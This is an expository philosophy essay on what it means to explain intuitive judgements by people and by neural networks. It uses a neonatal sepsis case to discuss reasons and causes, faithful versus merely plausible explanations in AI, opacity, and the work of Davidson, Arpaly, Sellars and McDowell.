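# Explaining Intuitive Judgements: Causes, Reasons and the Standards for Human and Machine Decisions

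## What a request for an explanation asks for

People make many judgements without conscious steps that they could report afterwards. They recognise a face, distrust a salesman or sense that a patient is getting worse, and can say little about how they knew. Psychologists call such judgements intuitive. Artificial neural networks, the kind of program behind most current AI, present a similar difficulty, since engineers can read every number inside a network and still be unable to say why a particular input led to a particular output. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have all written about what it would take to explain a judgement of either sort, but they do not always mean the same thing by "explain".

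An invented case helps distinguish the meanings. On a ward for newborn babies, a nurse with twenty years' experience tells the doctor that an infant has sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. At about the same time, a neural network connected to the infant's monitors gives a risk score of 0.93 and sets off an alarm. The doctor asks why. The nurse can say only that the baby looks wrong to her, and the network has no output except the score.

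The doctor's "why" could be any of three questions. The first is what caused the judgement, meaning which features of the infant led to the alarm and through what process in the nurse's brain or in the network. The second is what the judge saw as reasons for the judgement. This question concerns the judge's own point of view, and whether a network has one is disputed. The third is whether it was right to make the judgement at all. A positive blood test would largely settle the third question, but it would not show how the nurse knew.

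### Three kinds of reason

Philosophers match each question with a kind of reason. A normative reason is, in T. M. Scanlon's phrase, "a consideration that counts in favour of" an action or a belief. It need not be decisive. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, the fact that a joke is funny is a reason to tell it, and the fact that it will embarrass someone is a reason not to. A motivating reason is the consideration on which someone actually based a judgement or action. An explanatory reason is any fact that makes the judgement or action understandable, including facts the person did not think about.

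The three kinds of reason can differ in a single case. Suppose the nurse took the infant's refusal of his last feed as a sign of sepsis, and says so when asked. The refusal is her motivating reason, but it was not evidence of sepsis, because his father had fed him an hour earlier. The normative reason, which does support suspecting infection, is that his temperature had been swinging all night, though she had not seen the chart. An explanatory reason is that she had missed a septic infant the week before, which is why she was watching this cot so closely.

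Alvarez (2009), in *How many kinds of reasons?*, argues that these are three roles rather than three sorts of thing, and that one fact can fill any of them. In her example, a patient called Jess has an operation the next day. A nurse cites the operation to tell Jess that she ought to fast, and Jess later cites it to explain to a friend why she is not coming to dinner. Alvarez applies the scheme to beliefs as well as actions, which matters here because a diagnosis is a belief. She also describes someone with the paranoid delusion that MI5 is following him. The fact that he believes this explains why he goes about incognito, and it also justifies a visit to a psychiatrist. So a fact about one person's mind can be a good reason for doing something different from what it explains. On the ward, the fact that an experienced nurse is alarmed may be a good reason for the doctor to order a blood test,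 even if nobody learns what alarmed her.

Reasons are harder to classify when someone acts on a false belief. Othello kills Desdemona because he falsely believes that she has been unfaithful. No normative reason favours the killing. Her supposed infidelity motivates him, but the fact that he believes in it explains the killing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the two, partly on the ground that something that never happened cannot explain anything, though it notes that philosophers disagree about this. Alvarez goes further and denies that a falsehood is a reason at all, holding that Othello acts on an apparent reason.

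A related dispute concerns the doctor's last question, whether the nurse was still right if the blood test comes back negative. Objectivists hold that the facts alone determine what someone has reason to do. On their view, a host who unknowingly serves a poisoned cake does the wrong thing, and ignorance excuses the act but doesn't justify it. Perspectivists reply that people can only act on the information they have, and that someone who reasonably mistakes a glass of petrol for a gin and tonic has a reason to drink it. Judging whether an alarm was justified therefore requires choosing between two standards, the infant's true condition and the signs available when the alarm was raised.

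### Causes and justifications

A causal explanation of a judgement describes what produced it. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed over 250 publications on how people explain things to one another and found that a why-question nearly always contains a contrast. For example, a doctor who asks why a nurse suspects sepsis wants to know why the nurse suspects sepsis rather than a cold. People also do not expect an explanation to include every cause. They pick one or two, which is enough for most adults to explain to a child why a bouncing ball comes to rest, even though the causes of any physical event go back to the Big Bang.

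An investigator can find out which factors are causes by intervening, that is, by changing one factor while holding the others fixed and seeing whether the outcome changes. An engineer can run the infant's readings through the network again with only the heart rate altered. If the score drops below the alarm threshold, the heart rate made a difference. The nurse is harder to test because nobody can erase her memory of the night and have her assess the infant again, but a researcher could show her films of infants that differ only in skin colour.

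The method can miss causes if it changes only one factor at a time. If the heart rate and the temperature were each enough to set off the alarm, changing either one alone would not have stopped it, and a careless investigator would conclude that neither mattered. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, whose definition Miller reports, allow for this by letting a cause be a set of events. The events and the outcome must all have occurred, the outcome must depend on the events, so that it would not have occurred if they had been different, and the set must contain nothing irrelevant.

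A justificatory explanation is an account of why a judgement is correct or acceptable, whatever produced it. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) quotes a survey of AI research in which a justification explains why a decision is good and "may or may not do so by explaining how it was made". Miller borrows a related distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, between asking "how come?" and asking "what for?". Physics explains why planets are round, though they are not round for any purpose, whereas ball bearings are round because somebody designed them that way for a reason.

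The difference between what causes a decision and what justifies it matters in lending. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) describes this difference with two terms from the philosophy of science. In the context of discovery, someone arrives at a result, and in the context of justification, they give others reasons for it. According to the paper, existing tools for explaining credit-scoring systems show how a system reached its result, mostly for the benefit of developers, but don't provide the justification. The paper suggests that language models could write the justification from the case file and the output of those tools, supported by a layer of logical rules because language models sometimes present falsehoods as fact. The danger is that a program that took no part in the decision could write a justification that is legally sound but gives the applicant a wrong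 idea of why the bank turned her down.

### Faithful explanations and rationalisations

A post hoc rationalisation is a reason that someone gives after a judgement but that played no part in producing it. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations in Automated Decision-Making* (2018) observes that many people are good at constructing these rationalisations, especially for intuitive decisions, but we do not generally count them as adequate explanations. An explanation produced afterwards may still be accurate, including one from the many methods for explaining a neural network that run after the output has appeared.

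An explanation is faithful if it names what really produced the output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, contrast this with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They imagine a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects how the program reached it. They write that the worst case may be an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. An explanation can also be correct about the world and still be unfaithful. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) stresses that a sound argument for an answer may differ from how the model reached it. Similarly, the nurse's explanation would be correct but unfaithful if she cited the infant's swinging temperature but had read the chart only after she raised the alarm.

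Reading an explanation carefully does not show whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg exclude human ratings from the test, because people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users do not prove faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because the odd-looking highlights would make them distrust the wrong answers, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model works.

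A proper test of an explanation involves intervention, such as erasing the words it marks as most important and checking whether the output changes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adds that the check must be able to refute the explanation. It cites earlier work on methods that gave the same explanation even after researchers had replaced the model's weights with random numbers, which means that those methods explain nothing about the model. Even good tests rely on proxies, because nobody can observe a model's decision-making directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cautions that different proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to pass in every case, since any explanation simpler than the process leaves something out. They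 would rather ask how faithful a method is, for which tasks and on which inputs.

### Why a complete trace does not help

Reporting everything that happened inside a neural network is not the best way to explain its output faithfully, and a rough idea of how the network works helps to show why. In an ordinary program, an engineer can point to the line that sets off an alarm when the temperature passes 38 degrees. A neural network instead consists of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from the units before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a new number, often only if the sum exceeds a threshold. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the examples. This kind of processing is called sub-symbolic because many small calculations produce the result together, and no single part stands for a word such as "fever"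 or for a rule about it.

Brains seem to be similar in this respect. In WNYC Studios' *How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*, Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who did much to develop neural networks, compares memory to a hologram. Half a hologram still shows the whole image, only less sharply. He cites Karl Lashley, who removed pieces of rats' brains and found that the rats still remembered what they had learned. Hinton takes this to show that a memory is spread across many parts of the brain, and he doubts that a single cell could hold one.

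The individual steps in a neural network are not hard to follow, but large networks have billions of weights. Søgaard's *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* gives an example with just two steps. The first turns a number x into 3x + 4 if x is above 30, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The second takes the result, multiplies it by four and adds three if it is above 15, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. One can work out by hand that numbers up to 15 come out unchanged, numbers above 15 and up to 30 come out as 4x + 3, and larger numbers come out as 12x + 19.

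Søgaard argues that this size is what makes a model too hard for people to inspect. He takes a model that is easy to understand, such as a small decision tree (a short series of if-then questions), adds one suspect property at a time, and asks whether the model becomes hard to follow. Units without an obvious meaning do not make it hard to follow on their own. Physicists, for example, treat mass as one quantity without confusion, although it is the product of volume and density. Increasing the size does make a model hard to follow. A person can understand that a film review counts as favourable because eight positive words outweigh four negative ones, but a longer review soon has more of these words than short-term memory can hold. Søgaard admits he has no proof that size is the only cause.

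Shrinking the network is the natural remedy, and it has a price. Researchers can sometimes remove nineteen weights out of every twenty with only a small loss of performance, but out of a million weights that still leaves 50,000. Going further costs faithfulness, much as a half-page summary of *The Lord of the Rings* leaves out more than a full page does. Søgaard expresses the choice as a sum to be made as small as possible:

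mismatch with the original model's outputs + λ × number of parameters in the simplified model

The number λ (lambda) sets how much accuracy to give up for brevity. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) treats this trade-off as a dilemma for highly advanced systems, whose decisions may rest on billions of factors. A simplified explanation is less accurate, and an exact one "elucidates nothing".

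Few people who ask for an explanation need to know the whole process. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) reviews the philosophy of scientific explanation and argues that different types of explanation suit different goals. For example, when a model raises an alarm about an infant, the doctor needs to know whether the infant's heart rate or a loose sensor triggered it. Changing the sensor reading and checking whether the alarm persists could answer that without anyone understanding the model's weights.

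### Opaque to whom?

A process is opaque to people who cannot follow its route from input to output in terms they understand, so it can be opaque to one person and not to another. The nurse's judgement is opaque to her because she cannot report how she reached it, but it may be less opaque to an outside investigator. If a statistician found that mottling of the skin predicted nearly all the nurse's alarms, and then confirmed this with doctored films, the statistician would know something about her judgement that she does not. The reverse also happens, as when someone knows why she acted and keeps it to herself.

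Definitions of opacity for neural networks usually concern what outside observers can explain. Søgaard calls a network inference-opaque when experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input. He calls it training-opaque when they cannot say how the training data led to the weights. A doctor might give a patient either kind of explanation. Saying that a patch on the scan looks like a tumour is like explaining inference, and saying that earlier patients with the same symptoms had cancer is like explaining training. For the nurse, the second kind of explanation would have to cover the infants the nurse had cared for over twenty years.

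In his best-known comment on the subject, Hinton told *Wired* in 2018 that asking people to explain a decision forces them to "make up a story". The comment concerns whether people can see how they reached their own judgements. It was a remark in an interview, and experiments on people's stated reasons would have to show how often it is true. Some writers argue that because people and neural networks are alike, demanding explanations only from machines is a double standard. But even if Hinton is right about what people can report, an investigator might still discover what moved them.

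There is no settled view on which of the doctor's questions an explanation has to answer. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) asks whether explanations of AI should be like people's motivating reasons or like their explanatory reasons, and the wider literature has at least five positions on what would be enough. Some philosophers hold that reasons are causes, so whatever made the nurse suspect sepsis can be her reason even though she cannot state it. Others object that processes in a brain or a network cause judgements but cannot justify them, because justifying is something people do when they make claims and answer challenges. On a more modest view, an explanation is enough if it makes the behaviour of the nurse or the network intelligible and predictable. People who care most about results would accept a proven record of catching sepsis in place of an explanation. Others start from the position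 of the infant's parents and hold that the hospital owes them reasons, however good its record is.

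## The view that reasons are causes, even when a person cannot state them

If reasons are causes, the nurse may have had a reason to suspect sepsis even though she can say only that the baby looks wrong. Her reason would be whatever she noticed that caused her suspicion, whether or not she can report it. In the early 1960s many philosophers would have denied that reasons are causes. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, they thought that even "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" did not name a cause of his kneeling. The American philosopher Donald Davidson did the most to overturn that consensus. He made his argument in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), the first paper in his collection *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001).

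### What "because" adds

Davidson starts from what he calls rationalizations, which are explanations that give a person's own reason for acting, not excuses invented afterwards. A rationalization shows what the person saw in the action. It rests on a "primary reason", which is a belief joined to a "pro attitude". A pro attitude is any way of favouring actions of a certain kind, from a lifelong moral principle to a passing urge, and the belief is that this action is of that kind. For example, a man flips a switch because he wants to turn on the light and believes that flipping the switch will do it. People seldom mention both the attitude and the belief, because a listener can usually work out one from the other.

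A primary reason explains an action only under a particular description. Suppose that when the man flips the switch, he also alerts a prowler that he is home. Davidson holds that the man has done one thing, which can be described in several ways. His wish for light explains why he turned on the light, but not why he alerted the prowler.

None of this yet involves causes. The philosopher A. I. Melden, one of Davidson's targets, thought that a reason explains an action by showing how the action fits its circumstances. When a driver nears a turn, knows he ought to signal and raises his arm, we understand that he is signalling. Davidson replies that people can have a reason to do something and yet do it for a different reason. The driver might know he ought to signal but raise his arm to wave to a friend.

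Another of Davidson's examples is a man who exercises, wants to lose weight and thinks exercise will help. He might still be exercising only to impress a neighbour. Davidson proposes that the man exercises because he wants to lose weight only if that wish, together with his belief, causes the exercise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism* describes someone who moves a hand and wants to swat a fly, relieve a cramp and greet a friend. If only one of these aims explains the movement, Davidson would say it is the one that caused it.

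Davidson's argument is a challenge to rival theories more than a proof. He says that causation is the best account of the difference "failing a satisfactory alternative", and some philosophers have offered alternatives. Carl Ginet, for instance, holds that what matters is whether the person, while acting, intends that very action to satisfy a certain desire. That may work for the man with the fly, but it is harder to apply to the nurse, who does not know which feature of the infant she is responding to.

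Davidson's paper is about actions, but the nurse's suspicion is a belief. She can form it without wanting a diagnosis, so it does not require a pro attitude. But Davidson's distinction between having a reason and acting for that reason also has a counterpart for beliefs. Suppose the nurse had read the infant's chart and knew about the swinging temperature. She would have had good evidence of infection, but she might still have suspected it only because she had missed a septic infant the week before. On the causal view, the temperature was her reason only if learning about it helped to produce her suspicion.

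Another objection to Davidson's view is that laws about gases under pressure explain why a kettle whistles, but no comparable law covers how people respond to threats. Davidson answers that we often know a cause without knowing the law. Anyone who sees a rock hit a window knows what broke it, though nobody can state a law that predicts exactly which blows break which windows. A causal claim implies only that some law covers the two events under some description. If a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's newspaper causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's, no one looks for a law about pages 5 and 13. Similarly, the law that connects a reason with an action may be about neurons rather than reasons.

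If reasons are causes, people can also be mistaken about their own reasons. Davidson imagines someone who poisons Charles, wanting both to save him pain and to get him out of the way. The poisoner may be wrong about which motive caused the act. Davidson thought people generally know their reasons without needing evidence, so applying his view to intuition means allowing for much more ignorance of one's own reasons than he described.

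### How an event in the brain could be a reason

In a later paper, "Mental Events" (1970), Davidson tries to show how a thought can belong to the physical world without being reducible to physics. He begins with three claims that seem to conflict:

- Some mental events cause physical events, or are caused by them.
- Whenever one event causes another, a strict law covers the pair, meaning a law with no exceptions.
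- No strict law can predict or explain events described in mental terms.

Suppose the nurse's suspicion causes her finger to press the alarm button. The second claim implies that a strict law covers the suspicion and the movement. The third implies that this law cannot refer to the suspicion as a suspicion, so the suspicion must also have another description. Davidson thinks only physics can be expected to provide a complete system of strict laws, so this other description must be physical. An event with a physical description is a physical event, so the nurse's suspicion is a physical event, presumably in her brain. Davidson calls this position anomalous monism. It is monism because it holds that mental events are physical events, and "anomalous" means that no strict laws cover these events when they are described as mental.

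The third claim needs the most defence. Davidson asks what behaviour would show that a man believes there is life on Mars. The man might say "yes" when asked, but that shows he believes it only if he understands English, heard the question and meant to answer it. Each of these conditions uses another mental term. We also attribute beliefs to people in a way that keeps those beliefs reasonably consistent overall, and physics has no corresponding requirement. Davidson admits that these considerations are not a proof, and he assumes the other two claims.

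If Davidson is right, a burst of activity in the nurse's brain may also be her noticing that the infant's skin is mottled. It would then be a mistake to ask whether her reason or her neurons led to the alarm, just as it would be to ask whether the man flipped the switch or turned on the light. But not every brain event that helps cause her suspicion would be a reason. The earliest stages of vision, for example, probably don't amount to noticing or believing anything. Davidson doesn't offer a method for identifying which events are reasons. He says that someone who knew the entire physical history of the world might still be unable to explain a single mental event, described in mental terms.

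Alvarez (2008), in *Reasons and the ambiguity of 'belief'*, challenges the idea that a reason is a mental event. A woman gives her cousin money because she believes he needs it for his rent, and later finds out that he lied. It is false that he needed the money, but still true that she believed he did. Alvarez concludes that what motivated her was what she believed, rather than her state of believing it. By the same argument, the nurse's reason would be the infant's mottled skin, not an event in the nurse's brain.

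A defender of Davidson can accept this with the small concession that the nurse's reason is not, strictly speaking, an event in her brain. The reason is the mottled skin, and the brain event is her noticing it. Causation is still needed to settle which of the many things she noticed led her to suspect sepsis.

### Reasons a person would deny having

The moral philosopher Nomy Arpaly goes further than Davidson. In *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), she discusses Huck, the boy in Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* who travels down the Mississippi with Jim, a man who has escaped from slavery. Huck has grown up among slave owners and believes that helping Jim is stealing from Jim's owner. He sets off to report Jim, but when two armed men ask whether the man on his raft is black or white, he says white. He is ashamed of the lie and attributes it to weakness.

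On Arpaly's reading, Huck is wrong about himself. He has come to see Jim as a person like himself through their talks and the dangers they have shared, though he has never put this into words. He doesn't hand Jim over because he sees him as a person, and Jim's being a person is also why handing him over would be wrong. So Huck acts for a good moral reason and deserves credit for it, although he would sincerely deny having one. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett had earlier described the scene as a victory of sympathy over principle, and took sympathy to be a feeling rather than a response to reasons.

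The two readings differ over what Huck's reluctance to report Jim depended on. If Arpaly is right, Huck would have reported Jim if he hadn't come to see him as a person. On the other reading, Huck was simply too timid to go through with a betrayal, and his view of Jim made no difference. Nobody can check which reading is right, because Huck is fictional. The example shows that the idea of acting on an unrecognised reason is coherent, but not how often people do it.

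On Arpaly's reading, people can respond to reasons without thinking about them. Railton (2014), in *The affective dog and its rational tale*, suggests that they learn to do this. He defines intuition as spontaneous assessment without deliberation. Some psychologists had traced moral intuitions to fast, automatic emotional reactions, but Railton cites neuroscience research suggesting that the affective system, which produces feelings such as fear and unease, is a flexible learning system. Roughly, a feeling works as a forecast, and experience corrects it when things turn out better or worse than expected. After twenty years of seeing which infants became ill, the nurse's unease might respond to real signs of illness that she never learned to name.

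Learning can also go wrong. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* objects that even if moral intuitions come from a sophisticated learning system, philosophers are not entitled to rely on them without showing that they are trustworthy. The same objection applies to the nurse. If doctors had ordered fewer blood tests for darker-skinned infants, she would have heard of fewer confirmed infections among them, and her unease might have come to depend partly on skin colour. Railton's account can explain how an unstated response could be a response to good reasons, but someone would still have to examine what the nurse had learned from.

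### When the cause works in the wrong way

A reason can cause the action it favours without the person acting for that reason. Davidson's own example, in "Freedom to Act" (1973), is a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and knows that loosening his hold would do this. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His belief and desire caused the movement, but he did not let go intentionally. Philosophers call such cases deviant causal chains.

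Sometimes the causal chain goes wrong outside the body. In an example that Davidson takes from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at someone and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The philosopher David Armstrong proposed excluding such cases by requiring events to follow roughly the plan the person had in mind. This rules out the gunman's case because he planned to kill his victim with a bullet, not a stampede. The climber's case is harder because the chain goes wrong between his thoughts and his hand. Requiring the thought to make him want to let go first does not help, since that want could unnerve him too. Davidson despaired of ever specifying the right causal route.

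The same can happen with judgements. Suppose the nurse's son once had a mottled rash before a serious illness. The infant's mottled skin frightens her, and while frightened she would suspect sepsis in any baby she looked at. The mottling caused her suspicion, and mottling is a sign of sepsis, but it wasn't her reason for suspecting sepsis.

Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, argues that philosophers should respond to deviant chains by abandoning causal theories of action. He would build instead on Harry Frankfurt's idea that behaviour is action when the person guides it. Guidance seems to be what is missing in the climber's case, since he did not control his grip, whatever thoughts came before it. It is less clear that guidance can replace causation. Someone can fully control a hand movement and be glad both to swat a fly and to greet a friend, and his control does not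 settle which aim he was acting on.

Davidson concedes that causation is not enough for acting on a reason but maintains that it is necessary, which is all his 1963 argument needs. Other philosophers have tried to describe how a reason must cause an action for the person to be acting on that reason. Christopher Peacocke required the action to depend systematically on the content of the thought behind it. A climber who meant to let go would tighten his grip again if he saw that his companion had found a foothold, whereas a trembling hand would slip regardless. This requirement is not a complete definition, but it suggests how to tell many ordinary cases from deviant ones.

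### Whether being a reason makes a difference

Another objection is to Davidson's claim that mental events are physical events. A green pear on a kitchen scale moves the needle because of its weight, not its colour. Critics say that, on Davidson's view, a thought's mental properties are as irrelevant to its effects as the pear's colour is to the needle. If every cause needs a strict law, and strict laws mention only physical properties, then the nurse's suspicion moved her finger because of its electrical and chemical properties, and it would have made no difference that it was a suspicion of sepsis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* calls this perhaps the most serious and widespread criticism of his position.

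Davidson's defence begins from his view that causation is a relation between events, however they are described. On this view, a suspicion can cause a movement and still be a suspicion, even though it also has a physical description. Critics can accept this and still ask which of the event's properties made a difference to the effect, just as they can agree that a pear moved a scale's needle and ask whether its colour mattered.

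A better reply challenges an inference made by the philosopher Ted Honderich. He reasoned that, on Davidson's principles, an event must have physical properties to cause anything, and so only its physical properties are relevant to what it causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Anomalous Monism* points out that this treats what makes causation possible as if it were what is responsible for the effect. The reply blocks Honderich's inference but does not show that mental properties make a difference.

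To show this, defenders appeal to supervenience, the claim that two events cannot differ mentally without also differing physically. If the nurse had not suspected sepsis, her brain would have been different, and if her brain had been different in that way, her finger would not have pressed the button. It seems to follow that without the suspicion there would have been no alarm. *Can counterfactuals save mental causation?* points out that chaining "if" statements in this way is not valid in general. For example, if the infant had been born in another hospital, this nurse would not have been watching him. If this nurse had not been watching him, perhaps nobody would have raised the alarm. But it doesn't follow that nobody would have raised it in the other hospital, which has its own nurses. The paper judges Davidson's own argument invalid for this reason, but identifies a restricted form of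 the inference that is valid and uses it to argue that supervenience rules out the idea that mental properties do nothing. Raymont (1999), in *An Idle Threat*, also rejects the charge against Davidson.

The dispute remains open, but it matters less on the ward than in metaphysics. The doctor wants to know whether the nurse would have raised the alarm if she had not noticed the mottling, and that question has an answer even if philosophers never agree on which properties of a brain event are responsible for its effects.

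### Which unstated reason was it?

When people misreport their reasons, others can sometimes work out the real ones. Alvarez mentions Albert, who says he went to the library to borrow a book but really went because Helen, on whom he has a crush, was there. His friends might notice that he stays away when Helen does. Observers have much less evidence about the nurse's reasons. The infant was mottled, limp and breathing fast, and she had missed a case the week before. An observer could plausibly explain her judgement by any of these facts, and she could not confirm or deny the explanation. If nothing made one explanation true and the others false, the claim that she had an unstated reason would have no content.

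On the causal view, a nurse's explanation of why she suspects sepsis is true if the feature it cites helped to produce her suspicion. A researcher could test this by altering films of infants one cue at a time. The nurse watches a film of a mottled, limp, fast-breathing infant and says she suspects sepsis. She then sees versions in which the skin looks normal, the limbs move normally, or the breathing is slower. If her suspicion disappears only when the mottling does, the mottling is the cue that helped to produce it.

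Two cues might each be enough to alarm her, so the researcher would also have to remove cues together. Three cues that can each be present or absent give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions of the film. Ten cues give 1,024, though removing them only singly and in pairs would take 55 altered films. The researcher also needs a list of cues first, and interviews that try to draw out what experts notice can help supply one.

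Even a clear result might not show whether the mottling was a reason for the nurse's judgement or merely a trigger, as it was for the nurse who remembered her son's rash. Changing the films again would help to settle this, even if the nurse could not explain her judgement. Newborn babies often go mottled when they are cold, so the researcher could show the same mottled infant in a room where a visible thermometer reads 16 degrees. A nurse who was treating mottling as a sign of infection should then be less worried, because the cold accounts for it, while one who was simply frightened by the sight would probably be as worried as before.

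The films would still be only indirect evidence about that night. The nurse might rely on mottling when she watches films in a quiet room, but have relied on the infant's limpness when she stood at the cot. Her pattern of judgements makes one explanation of her alarm more probable than the others, much as a driver's habits make one explanation of a crash more probable. The pattern also doesn't show whether her suspicion was justified. The researcher knows from medicine, not from the films, that mottling is evidence of sepsis, and some philosophers deny that any discovery about what caused a judgement could justify it.

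## The view that brain processes cause judgements but cannot justify them

This view owes most to the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars. In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), he argues that to call a state knowledge is to place it in "the logical space of reasons", the space of "justifying and being able to justify what one says", rather than to describe it empirically, as a scientist might describe its duration or chemistry. The philosopher Tyler Burge later called the essay "the most influential paper of the period", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars*.

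Suppose a scanner recorded everything that happened in the nurse's brain in the minute before she raised the alarm. The doctor would then have a description of events. If he also said that she knew the infant had sepsis, he would be adding the claim that she had a right to say so and could defend it. Sellars holds that no description of brains or behaviour, however detailed, amounts to that claim. He thinks it "a radical mistake" to try to analyse facts about knowledge entirely into facts of other kinds, and compares this to the naturalistic fallacy in ethics, the supposed error of defining "good" as something like "pleasant".

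The philosopher John McDowell (2018), in *Sellars and the Space of Reasons*, points out that Sellars applies this claim to thoughts in general, including false ones, and not just to knowledge. So the nurse's suspicion belongs in the space of reasons even if she is wrong.

### Why a sensation is not yet evidence

Empiricist philosophers had often held that knowledge of the world rests on sensations, which people simply have and which support everything else they believe. Sellars calls this idea the Myth of the Given. In one common form, he argues, it combines three claims that cannot all be true:

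- Having a sensation of red is already a way of knowing that something is red.
- People can have sensations without learning how.
- People have to learn before they can know that anything is red.

A newborn baby can feel pain without being taught, but to know that he is in pain he would need the concept of pain, which he has not yet acquired. If this is right, a sensation is not itself a piece of knowledge. Sensations may still be necessary for knowledge, since a nurse who saw nothing could not know by looking that an infant's skin was mottled.

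A bare sensation cannot support a belief either. Evidence has to be something that could be true or false, such as that the infant's skin is mottled. The light striking the nurse's retina cannot be true or false, and it causes her to believe something as a blow causes her to bruise. Once she judges that the skin is mottled, she has something that could support a diagnosis. But to make that judgement, she must already know what mottling looks like and in what light she can judge it. Sellars concludes that no observation gives people knowledge by itself.

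Sellars thinks that a judgement must be more than a reliable sign of the facts to count as knowledge. He considers a person who says "This is green" only when she is looking at something green in good light. Other people could infer from her words that something green was there, but a thermometer is reliable in the same way and doesn't know the temperature. Sellars thinks that the speaker must also recognise the authority of her own report, which means knowing that when she says "This is green" in such conditions, the thing is generally green.

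This requirement seems to lead to a regress. She could learn that her reports are reliable only from earlier observations, but to make those observations she would already have had to know that her reports were reliable. Sellars answers that she needs the evidence now but didn't need it when she made the earlier reports. As a child she said "green" when adults showed her green things, without knowing anything about her reliability. As an adult she can remember such occasions and cite them as evidence.

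The nurse may be able to meet Sellars's condition even though she doesn't know which feature of the infant alarmed her, because she may know that babies who look wrong to her usually turn out to be ill. If the doctor challenges her, she can say that she has had this feeling a dozen times and was mistaken only twice. That is a justification, though it gives him no sign of infection to check for himself. The network's score of 0.93 may be just as reliable, but nothing in the network amounts to knowing that it is. The doctor can justify acting on the score, but that justification is his rather than the network's.

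### Excuses and justifications

In *Mind and World* (1994), McDowell develops Sellars's point with the example of a woman whom a tornado carries back to a town that has banished her. Nobody can blame her for being there, but the tornado has not given her the right to be there. If experience were only a physical impact on the senses, McDowell argues, it would likewise excuse the nurse for believing that the infant was mottled, since she could not help it, but it would not give her any grounds for the belief.

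Davidson responded that only a belief can be a reason for another belief, so experience causes beliefs but does not justify them. McDowell objects that a person's beliefs could then fit together perfectly and have nothing to do with the world. *Human Nature?* (Wright, 1996) describes what McDowell calls an "intolerable oscillation". Philosophers who fear that beliefs have lost contact with the world return to bare sensations, then find again that these cannot justify anything.

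McDowell tries to avoid this problem by denying that experience is merely an impact on the senses. When the nurse looks at the infant, she sees that his skin is mottled, and she can give this as a reason. Her experience draws on concepts she has learned, although she infers nothing. The philosopher Gareth Evans had pointed out that people can see far more shades of colour than they have words for, which suggests that experience is more detailed than our concepts. McDowell answers that someone can think of a shade as "that shade", provided she could recognise it again, at least for a while. The nurse might likewise have a concept of "that look" without being able to describe it. This would not help if she was alarmed by something she never consciously noticed.

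In his 2018 paper, McDowell adds that occupying the space of reasons means responding to reasons "as such". An animal that flees a predator has a reason that makes sense of its behaviour, but it cannot ask whether it ought to flee. McDowell thinks that language makes this possible, because someone who can say how things are can consider whether a fact is a reason for what she is inclined to do. The nurse can question her alarm in this way, by asking whether she is only nervous because of the infant she missed last week.

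McDowell's standard is stricter than Arpaly's. Huck responded to the fact that Jim was a person, but he never accepted it as a reason for lying to the armed men. He could step back from his inclination, and when he did, he condemned it. McDowell allows for responses that fall short of his standard. He credits animals with desires, awareness and even a kind of knowledge, and regards their behaviour as a forerunner of acting for reasons. Part of his disagreement with Arpaly may therefore be about how much "responding to a reason" should require.

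### What a person does and what her brain does

Daniel Dennett, in *Content and Consciousness* (1969), distinguished personal from sub-personal explanations. If we say that a woman pulled her hand off a hot stove because it hurt, we give a personal explanation, since it mentions what she felt and did. If someone asks how she could tell that the pain was in her hand, she has no method to report. A physiologist can describe the nerves that carry signals from her hand and the muscles that contract, but this sub-personal explanation is about parts of her, and her nerves do not feel pain.

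Similarly, cells in the nurse's visual cortex respond to edges and contrasts, but it is the nurse who suspects sepsis. The neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker call it a fallacy to attribute to the brain what only a whole person can do. In a paper on perception, McDowell describes the brain's workings as enabling a person to see. On that description, an account of the nurse's visual cortex explains how she can notice mottled skin, but does not settle whether noticing it gave her a good reason to suspect infection.

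Brain research can still be relevant to justification under this distinction. Suppose a neurologist finds that the nurse's sense of something wrong always comes just before a migraine, whichever baby she is looking at. The migraine was never her reason for the judgement, but the doctor now has a reason to discount her alarm. If the neurologist had instead found that her visual system detects mottling very accurately, the doctor would have had a reason to trust her alarm. Facts about causes can be evidence like any other facts once somebody cites them, but Sellars denies that a neural process could justify a judgement merely by producing it.

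### Brandom's game of giving and asking for reasons

Robert Brandom, a colleague of McDowell's at the University of Pittsburgh, describes justification as a social practice, mainly in *Making It Explicit* (1994). As *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) explains, Brandom takes the basic unit of language to be a move in a "game of giving and asking for reasons". Anyone who asserts something takes on a commitment, and the other players judge whether she is entitled to it, which Brandom calls scorekeeping.

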